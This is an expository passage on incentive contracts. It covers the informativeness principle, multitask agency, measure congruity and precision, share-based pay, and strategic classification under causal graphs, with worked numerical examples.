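Holmström's proof also relies on the *first-order approach*, which checks only that the agent cannot gain by working slightly more or slightly less. But a real agent may be more tempted to stop working altogether. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a condition for a measure to have value when the agent can make such large changes in effort, so a version of the principle holds without this approach.

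### Ten measures of one task, or of ten

Suppose the principal has *n* measures of a single task, each equal to effort plus its own independent noise with variance σ². All are equally reliable, so she pays the same rate on each. Let *b* now be the sum of these rates. One more unit of effort raises every measure by one unit and so earns the agent *b*. The variance of his pay is *b*²σ²/*n*, because some of the noise cancels out. The one-task formula becomes

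*b* = 1/(1 + *rc*σ²/*n*).

With *r* = *c* = σ² = 1, this is *n*/(*n* + 1):

| Measures of the task | Pay rate on each | Total pay rate | Effort | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

The weight on each measure (second column) falls as measures are added, but the agent works harder because each unit of effort now raises ten measures at once. The principal could write the same contract with a single rate of 0.91 on the average of the ten measures. As Holmström notes, an average of this kind is a sufficient statistic, meaning it retains all the information about effort in the separate measures. The number of pay rates in a contract is therefore a poor guide to how much information the contract uses.

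The result is very different if the ten measures belong to ten tasks that compete for the same hours. Let the agent's cost be half the square of his total effort, and let an hour on any task be worth 1 to the principal. He will divide his time among the tasks only if they all pay the same rate *b*. He then works *b* hours in total and bears the noise of ten measures, each at the full rate, which makes the joint surplus

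*b* − *b*²/2 − 10*b*²/2.

The best rate is 1/11, or 0.09, the same as the rate on each measure in the last row of the table. But here total effort is also only 0.09, and the surplus is 0.045. If the principal paid on just one task, the agent would put in 0.50 hours and the surplus would be 0.25. The principal should therefore choose one task and give up the other nine, unless she needs some work on each task or the tenth hour on one task is worth much less than the first hour on another.

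If the cost of each of the ten tasks instead does not depend on the others, the incentives are not diluted. She pays 0.50 on each task, and the total surplus is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5.

### The fixed cost of incentives

The competing tasks add a cost that the one-task model leaves out. In that model the first bit of effort costs the agent nothing, so a tiny pay rate is enough to produce a little effort. Suppose instead that effort *a* on a task costs *ka* + *a*²/2, so the marginal cost starts at *k* rather than at zero. Any pay rate below *k* then produces no effort, and at a rate of *k* the agent already requires a risk premium of *rk*²σ²/2. Holmström and Milgrom describe this as an inherent fixed cost of providing incentives.

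They give no formula for when the cost is worth paying, but one follows from their model. Let each unit of effort be worth *B* to the principal. The agent raises effort until his marginal cost, *k* + *a*, equals the pay rate *b*, so *a* = *b* − *k*. His cost of effort is then (*b*² − *k*²)/2, and

surplus = *B*(*b* − *k*) − (*b*² − *k*²)/2 − *r*σ²*b*²/2.

The slope with respect to *b* is *B* − *b* − *r*σ²*b*, which is zero at *b* = *B*/(1 + *r*σ²). This is the usual rate for a task worth *B*. But it is only the best of the rates that produce some effort, and the principal can also pay nothing and get a surplus of zero. Substituting the rate into the surplus gives

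surplus = *B*²/(2(1 + *r*σ²)) − *kB* + *k*²/2.

Treating this as a quadratic in *B*, and ruling out the low values of *B* for which effort would have to be negative, the task is worth paying for only if

*B* > *k*(1 + *r*σ²) + *k*√(*r*σ²(1 + *r*σ²)).

With *k* = 1, the threshold rises quickly as the measure gets noisier or the agent more risk-averse:

| *r*σ² | Threshold for *B* | Pay rate at the threshold | Effort at the threshold |
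|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 3.41 | 1.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 9.47 | 1.89 | 0.89 |

For a task with *B* = 3 and *r*σ² = 1, a principal who could see effort would ask for 2 units and create a surplus of 2. With hidden effort, the best positive pay rate is 1.5, which produces 0.5 units of effort and output worth 1.5. The effort costs 0.625 and the risk premium is 1.125, so the parties jointly lose 0.25. The principal does better to offer no incentive pay for the task, even though she has a usable measure of it and the first unit of effort is worth twice what it costs the agent.

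The last two columns show that the incentive rate jumps from zero once a task's value passes a threshold. When *r*σ² = 1, the rate goes from zero to 1.71 as the task's value passes 3.41.

A contract can become sparse in this way even when the tasks don't interact. Suppose an agent has twenty separate tasks worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and so on up to 4.0. If *k* = 1 and *r*σ² = 1, the principal pays on only three of them. If *k* = 1 and there is no noise, she pays on fifteen. If *k* = 0, the threshold is zero, so she pays on all twenty however noisy the measures are.

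The argument therefore depends heavily on *k*. If people do not dislike small amounts of work, as Holmström and Milgrom assume in their teacher example, *k* is zero or negative for the first hours of a job. But the relevant cost is the cost of adding this task to everything else the agent does. Someone who would happily do an hour of paperwork on an empty day may resent it at the end of a full one. Holmström and Milgrom say that the agent's other activities affect the size of the fixed cost, and the ten competing tasks are an extreme case. Once the agent earns 0.50 an hour on one task, he will not spend time on any other task for less. The fixed cost is thus a better argument for sparse contracts in busy jobs than in jobs with slack. Their paper does not estimate the fixed cost for any real job. Exact solutions in models of this kind also depend on quadratic costs, normally distributed noise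 and linear pay, as Galanti and colleagues point out.

This is consistent with the informativeness principle, because Holmström's 1979 theorem assumes that the agent's effort lies strictly between the lowest and highest possible levels, which excludes a task on which he does nothing. Extra free measures are still useful for any task the principal pays for, and they can make more tasks worth paying for. With *k* = *r*σ² = 1, using ten independent measures of a task instead of one lowers the threshold from 3.41 to 1.43.

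### Measures that cost money

Measurement is rarely free, because someone has to run the survey, check the figures and settle disputes about them. In the example with several measures of one task, the *n*th measure adds 1/(2*n*(*n* + 1)) to the surplus. The first adds 0.25, the second 0.083, the fifth 0.017 and the tenth less than 0.005. The principal should therefore use four measures if each costs 0.02, but only one if each costs 0.10. She can also save money by using a measure less often, for example only after poor results.

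Very noisy measures are the obvious ones to drop. Suppose the principal has one measure with a variance of 1 and another with a variance of 100. The best contract pays about 0.50 on the first and 0.005 on the second, and including the second raises the surplus by only half a percent. The informativeness principle still implies using it, but only on the assumption that using a measure costs nothing.

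These gains are hard to quantify outside simple models. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, in *The value of informativeness for contracting*, note that economists usually cannot solve for the best contract and see how it changes as a measure becomes more precise. They study a case they can solve, with a risk-neutral agent whose pay can't fall below a minimum. In this case, the best contract is a call option, which pays the agent only when performance exceeds a threshold. A less noisy measure directly lowers the value of the option, so the principal gives the agent less.

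Holmström's 1979 paper also gives a reason to use measures crudely. Under mild conditions, a principal can benefit from an informative measure by sorting its values into two groups and paying differently for each. This loses some information but is easier to administer, which Holmström suggests may explain why such contracts are common.

### When pay has a floor

Textbooks treat the informativeness principle as one of the few general results in contract theory. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability*, showed that it can fail when pay cannot go below zero. In their example, the agent's work can produce high or low output, and the principal also receives a signal, here imagined as a supervisor's report. Working costs the agent 1. The probabilities are:

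| Output and report | If he works | If he shirks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, favourable | 1/3 | 1/8 | 8/3 |
| High, critical | 1/3 | 1/8 | 8/3 |
| Low, favourable | 1/6 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Low, critical | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The report is informative, because a critical report after low output makes it more likely that the agent shirked, but the principal has no use for it. Both parties are risk-neutral, so she gets the most incentive for her money by paying only after high output, where the ratio is highest. A payment of 2.4 there is just enough to make the agent work, and the report adds nothing because the ratio is 8/3 whether it is favourable or critical. After low output he already gets zero, so she cannot punish him for a critical report. Rewarding him for a favourable one would weaken his incentive to work, since low output with a favourable report is still more likely if he shirks.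 The result does not depend on risk neutrality, since in another example the agent is risk-averse and the only optimal contract still leaves out an informative signal.

Information is useful in even fewer cases if the principal also cannot pay out more than the agent produces. If, in addition, higher output is stronger evidence of effort, the best contract pays the agent nothing when output is below a threshold and all of the output when it is above. A signal then matters only if it is informative about effort when output is at the threshold. Chaigneau and colleagues use this to question the common criticism that executive pay rewards luck. If a company has collapsed or had a spectacular year, finding out how much of the result was luck may not affect what the executive should get.

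Under that contract, a manager just below the threshold could put a little of his own money into the firm and collect the whole output. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2026), in *When Is (Performance-Sensitive) Debt Optimal?*, also require that one more unit of output never raise the manager's pay by more than one unit. The best contract is then debt. If the repayment is 100, investors take everything when output is 60, and when output is 140 they take 100 and the manager keeps 40. Managers and investors may also see credit ratings, market share and rivals' results, but the best contract uses these only to change the repayment, for example from 100 to 95 after a rating upgrade.

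Even that adjustment is worthwhile only if the signal says something about effort beyond the fact that output exceeded the repayment. In the simple case where the manager either works or shirks, the contract should ignore a signal if the ratio

Pr(output above repayment, signal | works) / Pr(output above repayment, signal | shirks)

is the same for every value of the signal. A measure that only helps to explain failures does not pass this test. Chaigneau and colleagues mention Enron, whose investors noticed its misleading accounts only when it was already going bankrupt, by which point a manager under such a contract would get nothing anyway.

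These results apply best to entrepreneurs and executives whose pay can reach its limits. A salesperson with a large commission usually earns more than the lower limit, so an unfavourable measure can still reduce their pay.

### Dividing a fixed bonus

Many employers set a total bonus and divide it among measures with weights that add up to 100%, so each new measure takes weight from the others. Holmström and Milgrom's model has no such limit, because the principal can raise any pay rate and lower the fixed sum to compensate.

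Suppose the pay rates add up to a fixed total. If all the measures concern one task, dividing the bonus among more of them reduces risk and leaves effort unchanged. If each measure concerns a separate task, and effort *a* on a task costs *ka* + *a*²/2, the result depends on *k*. When *k* = 0, effort on each task equals its pay rate, so total effort is the same however the principal divides the bonus. When *k* = 0.5 and the rates add up to 2, the agent supplies 1.5 units of effort if the principal puts the whole bonus on one task, 1 unit in total if she divides it evenly between two, and none if she divides it evenly among four.

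A limit on the total bonus can also lead the principal to exclude tasks when *k* = 0 if some are worth much less than others. Take three tasks worth 1, 0.8 and 0.2, with *r*σ² = 1. Without a limit, the best rates are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the rates can add up to at most 0.5, the best ones are 0.3, 0.2 and 0. The principal drops the least valuable task because any weight on it would do more good on the other two.

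### Contracts that agents do not understand

All these calculations assume the agent understands how his pay works. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond tested this in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (2023) at a large warehouse where workers fill customers' orders and bonuses depended on a worker's speed relative to a target. In an experiment with 1,294 new hires, the firm randomly assigned some to a scheme in which working faster now would raise their targets later. Workers who understood this had a reason to slow down, which economists call the ratchet effect.

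The researchers' model predicted that fully rational workers would reduce their effort by at least 5.5%, but the measured reduction was 0.1%, too small to distinguish from zero. The workers did respond to money, since their effort had risen by 12.5% when the firm added bonuses with fixed targets to its hourly wages. A further ten-month experiment gave 1,447 workers more time to learn, but their effort fell by only 1.0%.

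Abeler and colleagues then gave warehouse workers an online task with either the same kind of complex scheme or a simpler one that made it explicit that working faster now would lower their later pay. Workers slowed down more under the simple scheme. When asked about the best strategy, 44% of workers under the simple scheme mentioned the effect of present speed on future pay, compared with 19% under the complex one. People who scored higher on a short test of whether they stop to question intuitive answers were also more likely to notice the effect.

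Complexity helped in the warehouse because workers overlooked a part of the scheme that gave them a reason to work less, so this is not evidence for simple contracts. In the published version, *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality, and Effort Provision*, Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2025) conclude that the workers supplied more effort than fully rational ones would have, and that this improved efficiency.

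Inattention would be harmful if workers overlooked rewards instead. Suppose an agent is paid on ten measures of one task, at a rate of 0.09 each, but notices only three of them. He responds to a total rate of 0.27, while his pay still varies with all ten. The surplus is then 0.19, less than the 0.25 from a single measure that he understands. If he notices four, the ten measures are slightly better than one. Paying on the average of the ten would avoid the problem, as long as he sees that his effort raises it. The experiments do not show how many measures workers can follow, because the treatments varied how future targets depended on present speed, not how many measures there were.

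### What the 1991 paper proves about sparse contracts

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the principal may set a measure's rate to zero because the task isn't worth the fixed cost of incentives, because paying on the measure would draw effort away from something important that she can't measure, or because the right rate would be negative and the agent could lower the measure without any effort. Without such conditions, she should pay on every measure, as she does when tasks are independent and the first bit of effort on each is no burden to the agent. The paper doesn't prove that fewer measures are better in general.

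In the model, a principal sometimes needs to add a measure before it is worth paying on one she already has. The homeowner who pays her builder a fixed fee has a good measure of punctuality and none of quality. Suppose she finds a rough measure of quality with a variance of 4, while the measure of punctuality has a variance of 1 and *r* = 1. The builder is willing to work one hour without a bonus, and his marginal cost rises by 1 for each further hour. The job is worth twice the smaller of his efforts on quality and punctuality. He will work on both only if both pay the same rate. The best rate is 1/6 on each, so adding the measure of quality makes it worthwhile to pay for punctuality too.

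## How much is a single imperfect measure worth?

In most of the examples so far, each measure has tracked a single task, but real measures usually respond to several things an agent can do, some of which may be useless to the principal. Until 1992, Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorized. A mechanic could raise those profits by finding real faults or by talking customers into repairs they did not need. Mechanics misled customers, California officials prepared to close the company's repair business across the state, and Sears abolished the scheme. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, cites this case as an example of what the management scholar Steven Kerr called "the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". Gibbons admits with some embarrassment that the one-task model cannot even represent this folly.

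A measure can lose value because it rewards the wrong mix of effort, as at Sears, or because it is noisy and so adds a risk premium to pay. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that a contract based on a measure that differs from the principal's objective will generally fail to produce the ideal effort, even from a risk-neutral agent, who requires no risk premium. One of Baker's applications is the sales commission on revenue, which rewards a salesperson for any discount that wins an order, even if the discount makes the order unprofitable.

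Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie brought this problem into the linear model with several tasks in 1994. They called the match between a measure and the principal's objective *congruity*. In a 2002 paper, *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker measured this match by the cosine of an angle. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, showed that the square of this cosine gives the fraction of the possible surplus that remains despite the distortion.

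### Congruity and precision

Suppose there are two tasks with equal and independent costs, so that effort costs the agent (*a*₁² + *a*₂²)/2. A unit of effort on task *i* is worth *B*ᵢ to the principal. She has one measure,

measure = *y*₁*a*₁ + *y*₂*a*₂ + ε,

where *y*₁ and *y*₂ are its sensitivities, the amounts by which it rises with one more unit of effort on each task. At a pay rate *b*, that unit earns the agent *by*ᵢ, and its marginal cost is *a*ᵢ, so he chooses *a*ᵢ = *by*ᵢ. The pay rate determines how hard he works, but it has no effect on the mix, which depends only on *y*₁ and *y*₂.

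Write *B*·*y* for *B*₁*y*₁ + *B*₂*y*₂, and *y*·*y* for *y*₁² + *y*₂². The joint surplus is then

*b*(*B*·*y*) − *b*²(*y*·*y*)/2 − *rb*²σ²/2.

Setting its slope to zero gives the best pay rate, *b* = *B*·*y*/(*y*·*y* + *r*σ²), and substituting this back leaves

surplus = (*B*·*y*)²/(2(*y*·*y* + *r*σ²)).

A principal who could see effort would ask for *a*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ and create a surplus of *B*·*B*/2, known as the first-best surplus. Budde's decomposition comes from writing the actual surplus as a share of this one and splitting the share into two factors:

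surplus = (*B*·*B*)/2 × (*B*·*y*)²/((*B*·*B*)(*y*·*y*)) × 1/(1 + *r*σ²/(*y*·*y*)).

The middle factor, congruity, is the squared cosine of the angle between *B* and *y* when they are drawn as arrows. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The last factor, *precision*, is the share of the remaining value left after the risk premium. It depends on the noise relative to the measure's response to effort, so it is the same whether the company counts sales in dollars or cents.

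In Gibbons's simple cases, congruity is 0.5 if the principal values both tasks equally and the measure responds to only one. It is also 0.5 if she values one task and the measure responds equally to both, which roughly describes Sears. If she values one task and the measure responds only to the other, congruity is zero and the contract creates no value. Because the factors multiply, a contract based on a measure with a congruity of 0.5 can never create more than half the first-best surplus, however accurate the measure is.

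For a worked example, take a salesperson who can win new orders or look after existing customers. A unit of effort on either is worth 1 to the company, so the first-best surplus is 1. With *r* = 1, three possible measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Sensitivity to winning orders | Sensitivity to customer care | Noise variance | Congruity | Precision | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
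| This month's orders | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| This year's orders | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Five-year profit | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Five-year profit is exactly what the company wants, but it is the worst of the three measures to pay on because so much else affects it. This year's orders are the best measure, even though they respond only half as strongly to customer care as to winning orders. The salesperson puts 0.46 units of effort into orders and 0.23 into customers, and this mix loses only a tenth of the potential surplus. Small errors in the mix lose little surplus because the cosine of a small angle is close to 1.

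If the salesperson were risk-neutral, precision would be 1 for all of them and five-year profit would be the best measure. With these variances, though, the company should switch to this year's orders once *r* exceeds about 0.03.

It is less clear how much precision matters in practice. Gibbons drops risk aversion from most of his models and concludes that alignment matters more than noise. If precision matters, firms in more uncertain businesses should use weaker incentives, but Canice Prendergast, in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002), found little convincing support for this in earlier empirical research.

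### A good predictor can be a bad measure

A measure that predicts the outcome well can still be a poor basis for pay, a point Gibbons credits Baker with clarifying. For example, a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price may move together because the business cycle affects both. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, while the share price also reflects long-run ones, so a manager paid on earnings has reason to neglect the long run.

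A measure's correlation with profit can differ widely from its congruity. Suppose, as an extreme case, that profit is *a*₁ + *a*₂ + η, where η is luck, and that the measure is *a*₁ + η. An agent on a fixed contract supplies the same effort every month, so all the variation in both figures comes from luck. Their correlation is therefore exactly 1, but the measure's congruity is only 0.5. A different measure, *a*₁ + *a*₂ plus unrelated noise, would have no correlation with profit from month to month but a congruity of 1.

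To learn a measure's congruity, a principal therefore needs to know how both the measure and the outcome change when an agent works differently, for example after a change in the contract. She can't learn it from records in which effort never changes.

### When the distorted measure is better

The decomposition assumes that the tasks are equally costly and do not interact. Budde gives an example in which effort on one task makes the other easier. The principal values only task 1, and effort costs the agent *a*₁² − *a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂². She can pay on *a*₁ plus noise with a variance of 1, which is perfectly aligned, or on *a*₁ + *a*₂ plus noise with a variance of 2, which also rewards task 2. Both measures have the same ratio of *y*·*y* to σ², so under the original formula they are equally precise and the aligned one is always better.

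But the principal does better with the distorted measure if *r* is greater than 2. Here is what it takes to get one unit of effort on task 1 from each measure:

| | Aligned measure | Distorted measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pay rate | 1.5 | 1 |
| Effort on task 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cost of effort | 0.75 | 1 |
| Risk premium | 1.125*r* | *r* |

Even under the aligned measure, the agent does some of task 2 because it makes task 1 easier. Under the distorted measure, the principal pays him to do more of it, which makes task 1 easier still and allows a lower pay rate. The extra work on task 2 costs 0.25 and the lower pay rate saves 0.125*r* in risk premium, so the saving exceeds the cost when *r* is above 2. This threshold is the same for any amount of effort on task 1, because every cost in the table grows with the square of that amount.

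The angle between *B* and *y* does not capture this because the surplus depends on the agent's effort, which depends on the agent's costs as well as the measure. Without risk aversion, the distorted measure yields three quarters of the first-best surplus, although the original formula gives it a congruity of only 0.5. Budde's general version weights both congruity and precision by the costs of effort. At *r* = 2, the aligned measure then has a congruity of 1 and a precision of 1/4, and the distorted measure has a congruity of 3/4 and a precision of 1/3, so the product is 1/4 for each.

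Budde describes the 3/4 as the squared cosine of the angle between the ideal and induced efforts. This is correct only if the definition of the angle also accounts for the costs of effort, since the ordinary angle gives 0.9. Redefining the tasks as the sum and difference of the two efforts would restore the original formula, but an employer can't assign "task 2 minus task 1" as a job.

Unequal costs cause the same problem even when tasks don't interact. *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off* (Schnedler, 2006) looks for the best measure among all those with the same ratio of *y*·*y* to σ². An aligned measure is sure to be best, whatever the principal values, only if all tasks are equally costly and independent. Otherwise the best measure shifts weight toward the less costly tasks, where a given amount of risk induces more effort. Suppose task 1 is worth nine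 times as much as task 2, its marginal cost rises 17 times as fast, and the ratio equals *r*. Schnedler's formula then gives the two tasks equal weight in the best measure.

Adjusting the ratio for costs makes aligned measures the best again. But the principal then has to know how hard the agent finds each task, and Schnedler points out that the agent has an incentive to misrepresent this.

### What a second measure adds

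A principal with one measure can change only the amount of effort. A second measure may let her change the mix as well, but only if it responds to the tasks in different proportions from the first, as Thiele (2007) points out in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*. Otherwise it can only reduce noise, like the ten measures of a single task.

In a hypothetical repair shop like those at Sears, a mechanic puts effort *a*₁ into necessary repairs and *a*₂ into selling unnecessary ones, with equal and independent costs. Necessary repairs are worth 1 per unit to the company, and unnecessary ones are worth nothing after refunds and complaints. Repair profits are *a*₁ + *a*₂ plus noise. The company then starts inspecting a sample of repairs, which gives it a second measure, equal to *a*₂ plus noise. The two noise terms are independent, each with variance 1, and *r* = 1.

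The inspections are worthless on their own, since they respond only to work the company does not want. They also can't filter any luck out of repair profits. Their one use is to let the company deduct pay for unnecessary repairs. With the best pay rate on repair profits in each case, the results are:

| Deduction rate on inspections, as a share of the rate on profits | Congruity | Precision | Joint surplus |
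|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.167 |
| One half | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.200 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.167 |

The best contract pays 0.40 on profits and deducts 0.20 on inspections. The mechanic's pay is less precise because it now carries noise from two measures, but the better mix of effort outweighs the extra risk. Deducting at the full rate would remove the distortion completely, but in this example the additional risk would cancel the whole benefit of having inspections.

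Thiele shows more generally that if the principal has at least as many measures as tasks, and each measure gives some information about effort that the others don't, she can combine them so that the agent chooses the ideal mix of effort. But Thiele also finds that removing all the distortion is best only if the same combination makes the overall measure as precise as possible.

With equal and independent costs, this requires the noise in the measures to follow the same pattern as their responses to effort. The repair shop would meet this condition if the luck that affects inspections also affected profits, and profits had an equal amount of separate luck. Deducting for inspections at the full rate would then cancel the shared luck while correcting the mix. The condition also holds for equally reliable, independent measures of separate, equally costly tasks. It fails if one of those measures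 is noisier than the other, which is why the 1991 rule gave two equally valuable tasks pay rates of 0.5 and 0.2.

Thiele's condition also depends on the agent's abilities, because these determine how hard each task is for the agent. Two people in the same job, evaluated on the same measures, may therefore need different contracts.

The principal does not always need as many measures as tasks. A single perfectly congruent measure is enough to get the mix of effort right, and so is a small set of measures that together reflect her objective. Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, studies such sets using a management tool that tracks financial results alongside measures like customer satisfaction. He calls a set balanced if any change in the agent's behaviour that affects only one measure also affects the principal's objective. Repair profits and inspections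 form a balanced set, because unnecessary repairs raise profits but show up in the inspections.

Budde proved that a balanced set of measures can produce the first-best surplus if the agent is risk-neutral. If no measure in the set duplicates the others, the best contract uses all of them, and leaving one out lowers congruity. This is an argument against sparse contracts, but the result leaves out the risk that each measure adds and assumes that a court can check every measure. Budde doubts that courts can check many non-financial measures, since companies often base them on surveys that the law does not regulate as it does financial accounts.

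### Paying managers in shares

A listed company's share price is appealing as a single measure because it is investors' estimate of the value that the owners want to increase. Its weakness, Paul (1992) argues in *On the Efficiency of Stock-Based Compensation*, is that the weights it gives to information can be good for estimating value but bad for judging effort.

Investors who know a manager's contract can work out how hard the manager will try, so they use news about a project to learn how much luck has helped or hurt it. If the project's value is very uncertain, the news can change their estimate a lot, and the price gives it a large weight. A contract should usually give such news a small weight. The accounting researchers Rajiv Banker and Srikant Datar showed in 1989 that, for a single task, a measure deserves more weight if it is less noisy or more sensitive to the agent's actions.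 *Aggregated Estimates* (Bonham and Riggs-Cragun, 2021) reports a similar objection to paying on accounting totals, which add and subtract the underlying accounts with equal weights.

Paul's results concern a market that observes every project's profitability equally well. Pay in shares then gives each project a weight unrelated to how productive the manager's effort is there, and the projects that are least informative about effort get the most weight. Investors also have the greatest incentive to gather information about those projects.

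To see how large the effect can be, suppose a manager runs two projects, and a unit of effort on either adds 1 to the company's value. Luck adds an amount with a variance of 1 to project A and 9 to project B. Investors observe each project's value with an error whose variance is 1. If they combine the news as well as possible, the weight on each project is the variance of its luck divided by the variance of luck and error together:

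- The price puts a weight of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50 on the news about A and 9/(9 + 1) = 0.90 on the news about B.
- As measures of effort, the two pieces of news have noise variances of 2 and 10. With *r* = 1 and equal, independent effort costs, the best contract pays 1/3 = 0.33 on A and 1/11 = 0.09 on B.

Paying on the two pieces of news separately creates a surplus of 0.21, compared with only 0.10 from paying on the share price at the best possible rate. The price has a congruity of 0.92, since it rewards work on both projects, but a precision of 0.11, because most of what it adds to pay is luck from project B. If the manager could do nothing to affect project B, the contract should ignore the news about B, but the price would still give it a weight of 0.90.

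The case for share-based pay is that owners often cannot write a contract on everything investors know. *Earnings Management, Incentive Contracts and Private Information Acquisition* describes the share price as a way for the market to monitor managers, because it combines information from many investors, and credits the idea to Holmström and Jean Tirole. The realistic alternative may be accounting earnings, which a manager can raise this year by cutting research that would pay off in ten years. If investors can see the cut, the share price falls. A price with a precision of 0.11 can still be better than an accurate measure that gives the manager no reason to protect the company's future.

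The owners can also pay the manager on both the share price and another measure. In the example, suppose they can contract directly on the news about project A but not on the news about B. If they pay 0.10 on the share price and 0.28 on the news about A, the manager faces the same incentives and risk as under the best contract, and the surplus returns to 0.21. The price contains the information about B that the owners cannot contract on directly, and the separate payment corrects the weight on A.

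These calculations assume that the manager affects the price only through productive work. In *Information Aggregation, Investment, and Managerial Incentives*, Albagli, Hellwig and Tsyvinski study a market in which the price is systematically higher than the dividends investors should expect. A manager whose pay is tied to that price gains from investment decisions that inflate it, even when those decisions harm shareholders.

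## How can paying on one proxy direct effort to many causes?

Pay tied to a share price can reward a manager for good work of almost any kind, including work that the owners never thought of measuring. Computer scientists have reached a more general version of this idea by studying people who learn how an algorithm scores them, for a loan, a job or a university place, and change their behaviour to score better. Whoever sets the score corresponds to the principal, and the person scored corresponds to the agent, although the reward is usually a decision rather than money.

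Early work in this field treated all such changes as cheating. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, contrasts it with later work in which some changes make people better at what the score is meant to predict. A student who studies harder to get into a school becomes a better candidate. Someone who opens extra credit cards to raise a credit score does not become more likely to repay a loan. To tell these cases apart, a principal needs to know which changes affect the outcome itself and which affect only the score.

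### Causal graphs

A *causal graph* has a point for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. The arrows never form a loop. A cause is *upstream* of its effects, including indirect ones, and the effects are *downstream* of it.

In the simplest graphs, each arrow has a number, which is how much the second variable rises when the first rises by one unit. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) calculates the total effect of one variable on another by multiplying the numbers along each path and adding the products. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 units of knowledge and each unit adds 3 points to an exam score. The hour then adds 6 points through knowledge. If it also adds 1 point by making the student familiar with the exam's format, the total effect is 7 points.

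Whether rewarding a proxy improves the quality it stands for can depend on which one causes the other. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, imagine a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing builds skill, applicants who respond by contributing more become better engineers. But if skilled engineers merely tend to contribute more, the extra contributions don't make anyone more skilled. The company's records of past applicants could look the same in both cases.

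Miller and colleagues define *improvement* as the average change in the outcome after people respond to the score. If the outcome does not rise on average, the score encourages *gaming*. Under this definition, a score can encourage improvement even if it rewards only an effect of the outcome and none of its causes.

### A cause, an outcome and a proxy

Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023) explore this possibility in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*. In their setting, *causal strategic prediction*, an institution publishes a score based on several observable variables. People know the causal graph and have a limited budget for changing variables. They cannot change the outcome directly, but they can change any other variable, and each change affects everything downstream in the graph.

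The main illustration is admission to a PhD programme. The committee wants applicants with research ability, which it can observe only later. Mathematics courses are upstream of research ability because they improve it. Recommendation letters are downstream because good research leads to good letters, but a letter doesn't make anyone a better researcher. Applicants cannot easily change their letters directly, so the best way to get better ones may be to do better research.

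The smallest example is a chain with one cause, one outcome and one proxy. The agent puts effort *a* into the cause. Each unit of effort raises the outcome by 1, and each unit of the outcome raises the proxy by *s*, the proxy's sensitivity. (From here on, *s* no longer stands for the fixed part of pay.) The agent can also raise the proxy directly by an amount *m* without changing the outcome, which is called *manipulation*. The agent can choose any combination for which *a*² + *m*² is at most 1.

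Suppose the institution rewards only the proxy. A unit of effort on the cause then earns *s* times as much as a unit of manipulation. The marginal cost of each is proportional to its amount, so the agent chooses *a*/*m* = *s*:

| Sensitivity *s* | Effort on the cause | Manipulation | Share of budget spent on the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 90% |
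| 10 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 99% |

The most effort any score could induce on the cause is 1. When *s* is 10, rewarding the proxy induces nearly that much, even though the proxy has no effect on the outcome.

A high *s* is not enough by itself, because *s* depends on the units. If an institution starts marking a test out of 100 instead of 10, *s* becomes ten times as large, but a unit of manipulation becomes a tenth as large. The relevant comparison is between how far a given amount of effort moves the proxy through the outcome and how far the same amount moves it directly.

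### Accurate scores and useful ones

An institution usually wants its score both to predict the outcome accurately and to improve it. Yan and colleagues prove that these aims do not conflict if every variable in the score is upstream of the outcome (their Proposition 1). The best score for both purposes is the expected outcome given its direct causes. An agent who maximizes this score also maximizes his own outcome, because he cannot change the luck that directly affects the outcome. No other score is more accurate, because no upstream variable contains information about that luck.

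A downstream variable does contain it, so adding one can make predictions more accurate while giving people a reason to manipulate. Proposition 2 shows that the resulting conflict can be severe or negligible. The proof uses the chain, with so much luck in the outcome that the cause predicts it poorly, and a proxy with almost no noise of its own. In one version of their numbers, the cause and the luck each have a variance of 10 and the proxy's noise has a variance of 0.0001. The results then depend on *s*:

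- With *s* = 0.1, a score based on the cause achieves the full improvement of 1 but has a mean squared error of 10. A score based on the proxy has an error of only 0.01 but achieves an improvement of 0.10. Any score with a very small error must rely almost entirely on the proxy, so it has the same weakness.
- With *s* = 10, a score based on the proxy has an error of about 0.000001 and achieves an improvement of 0.995.

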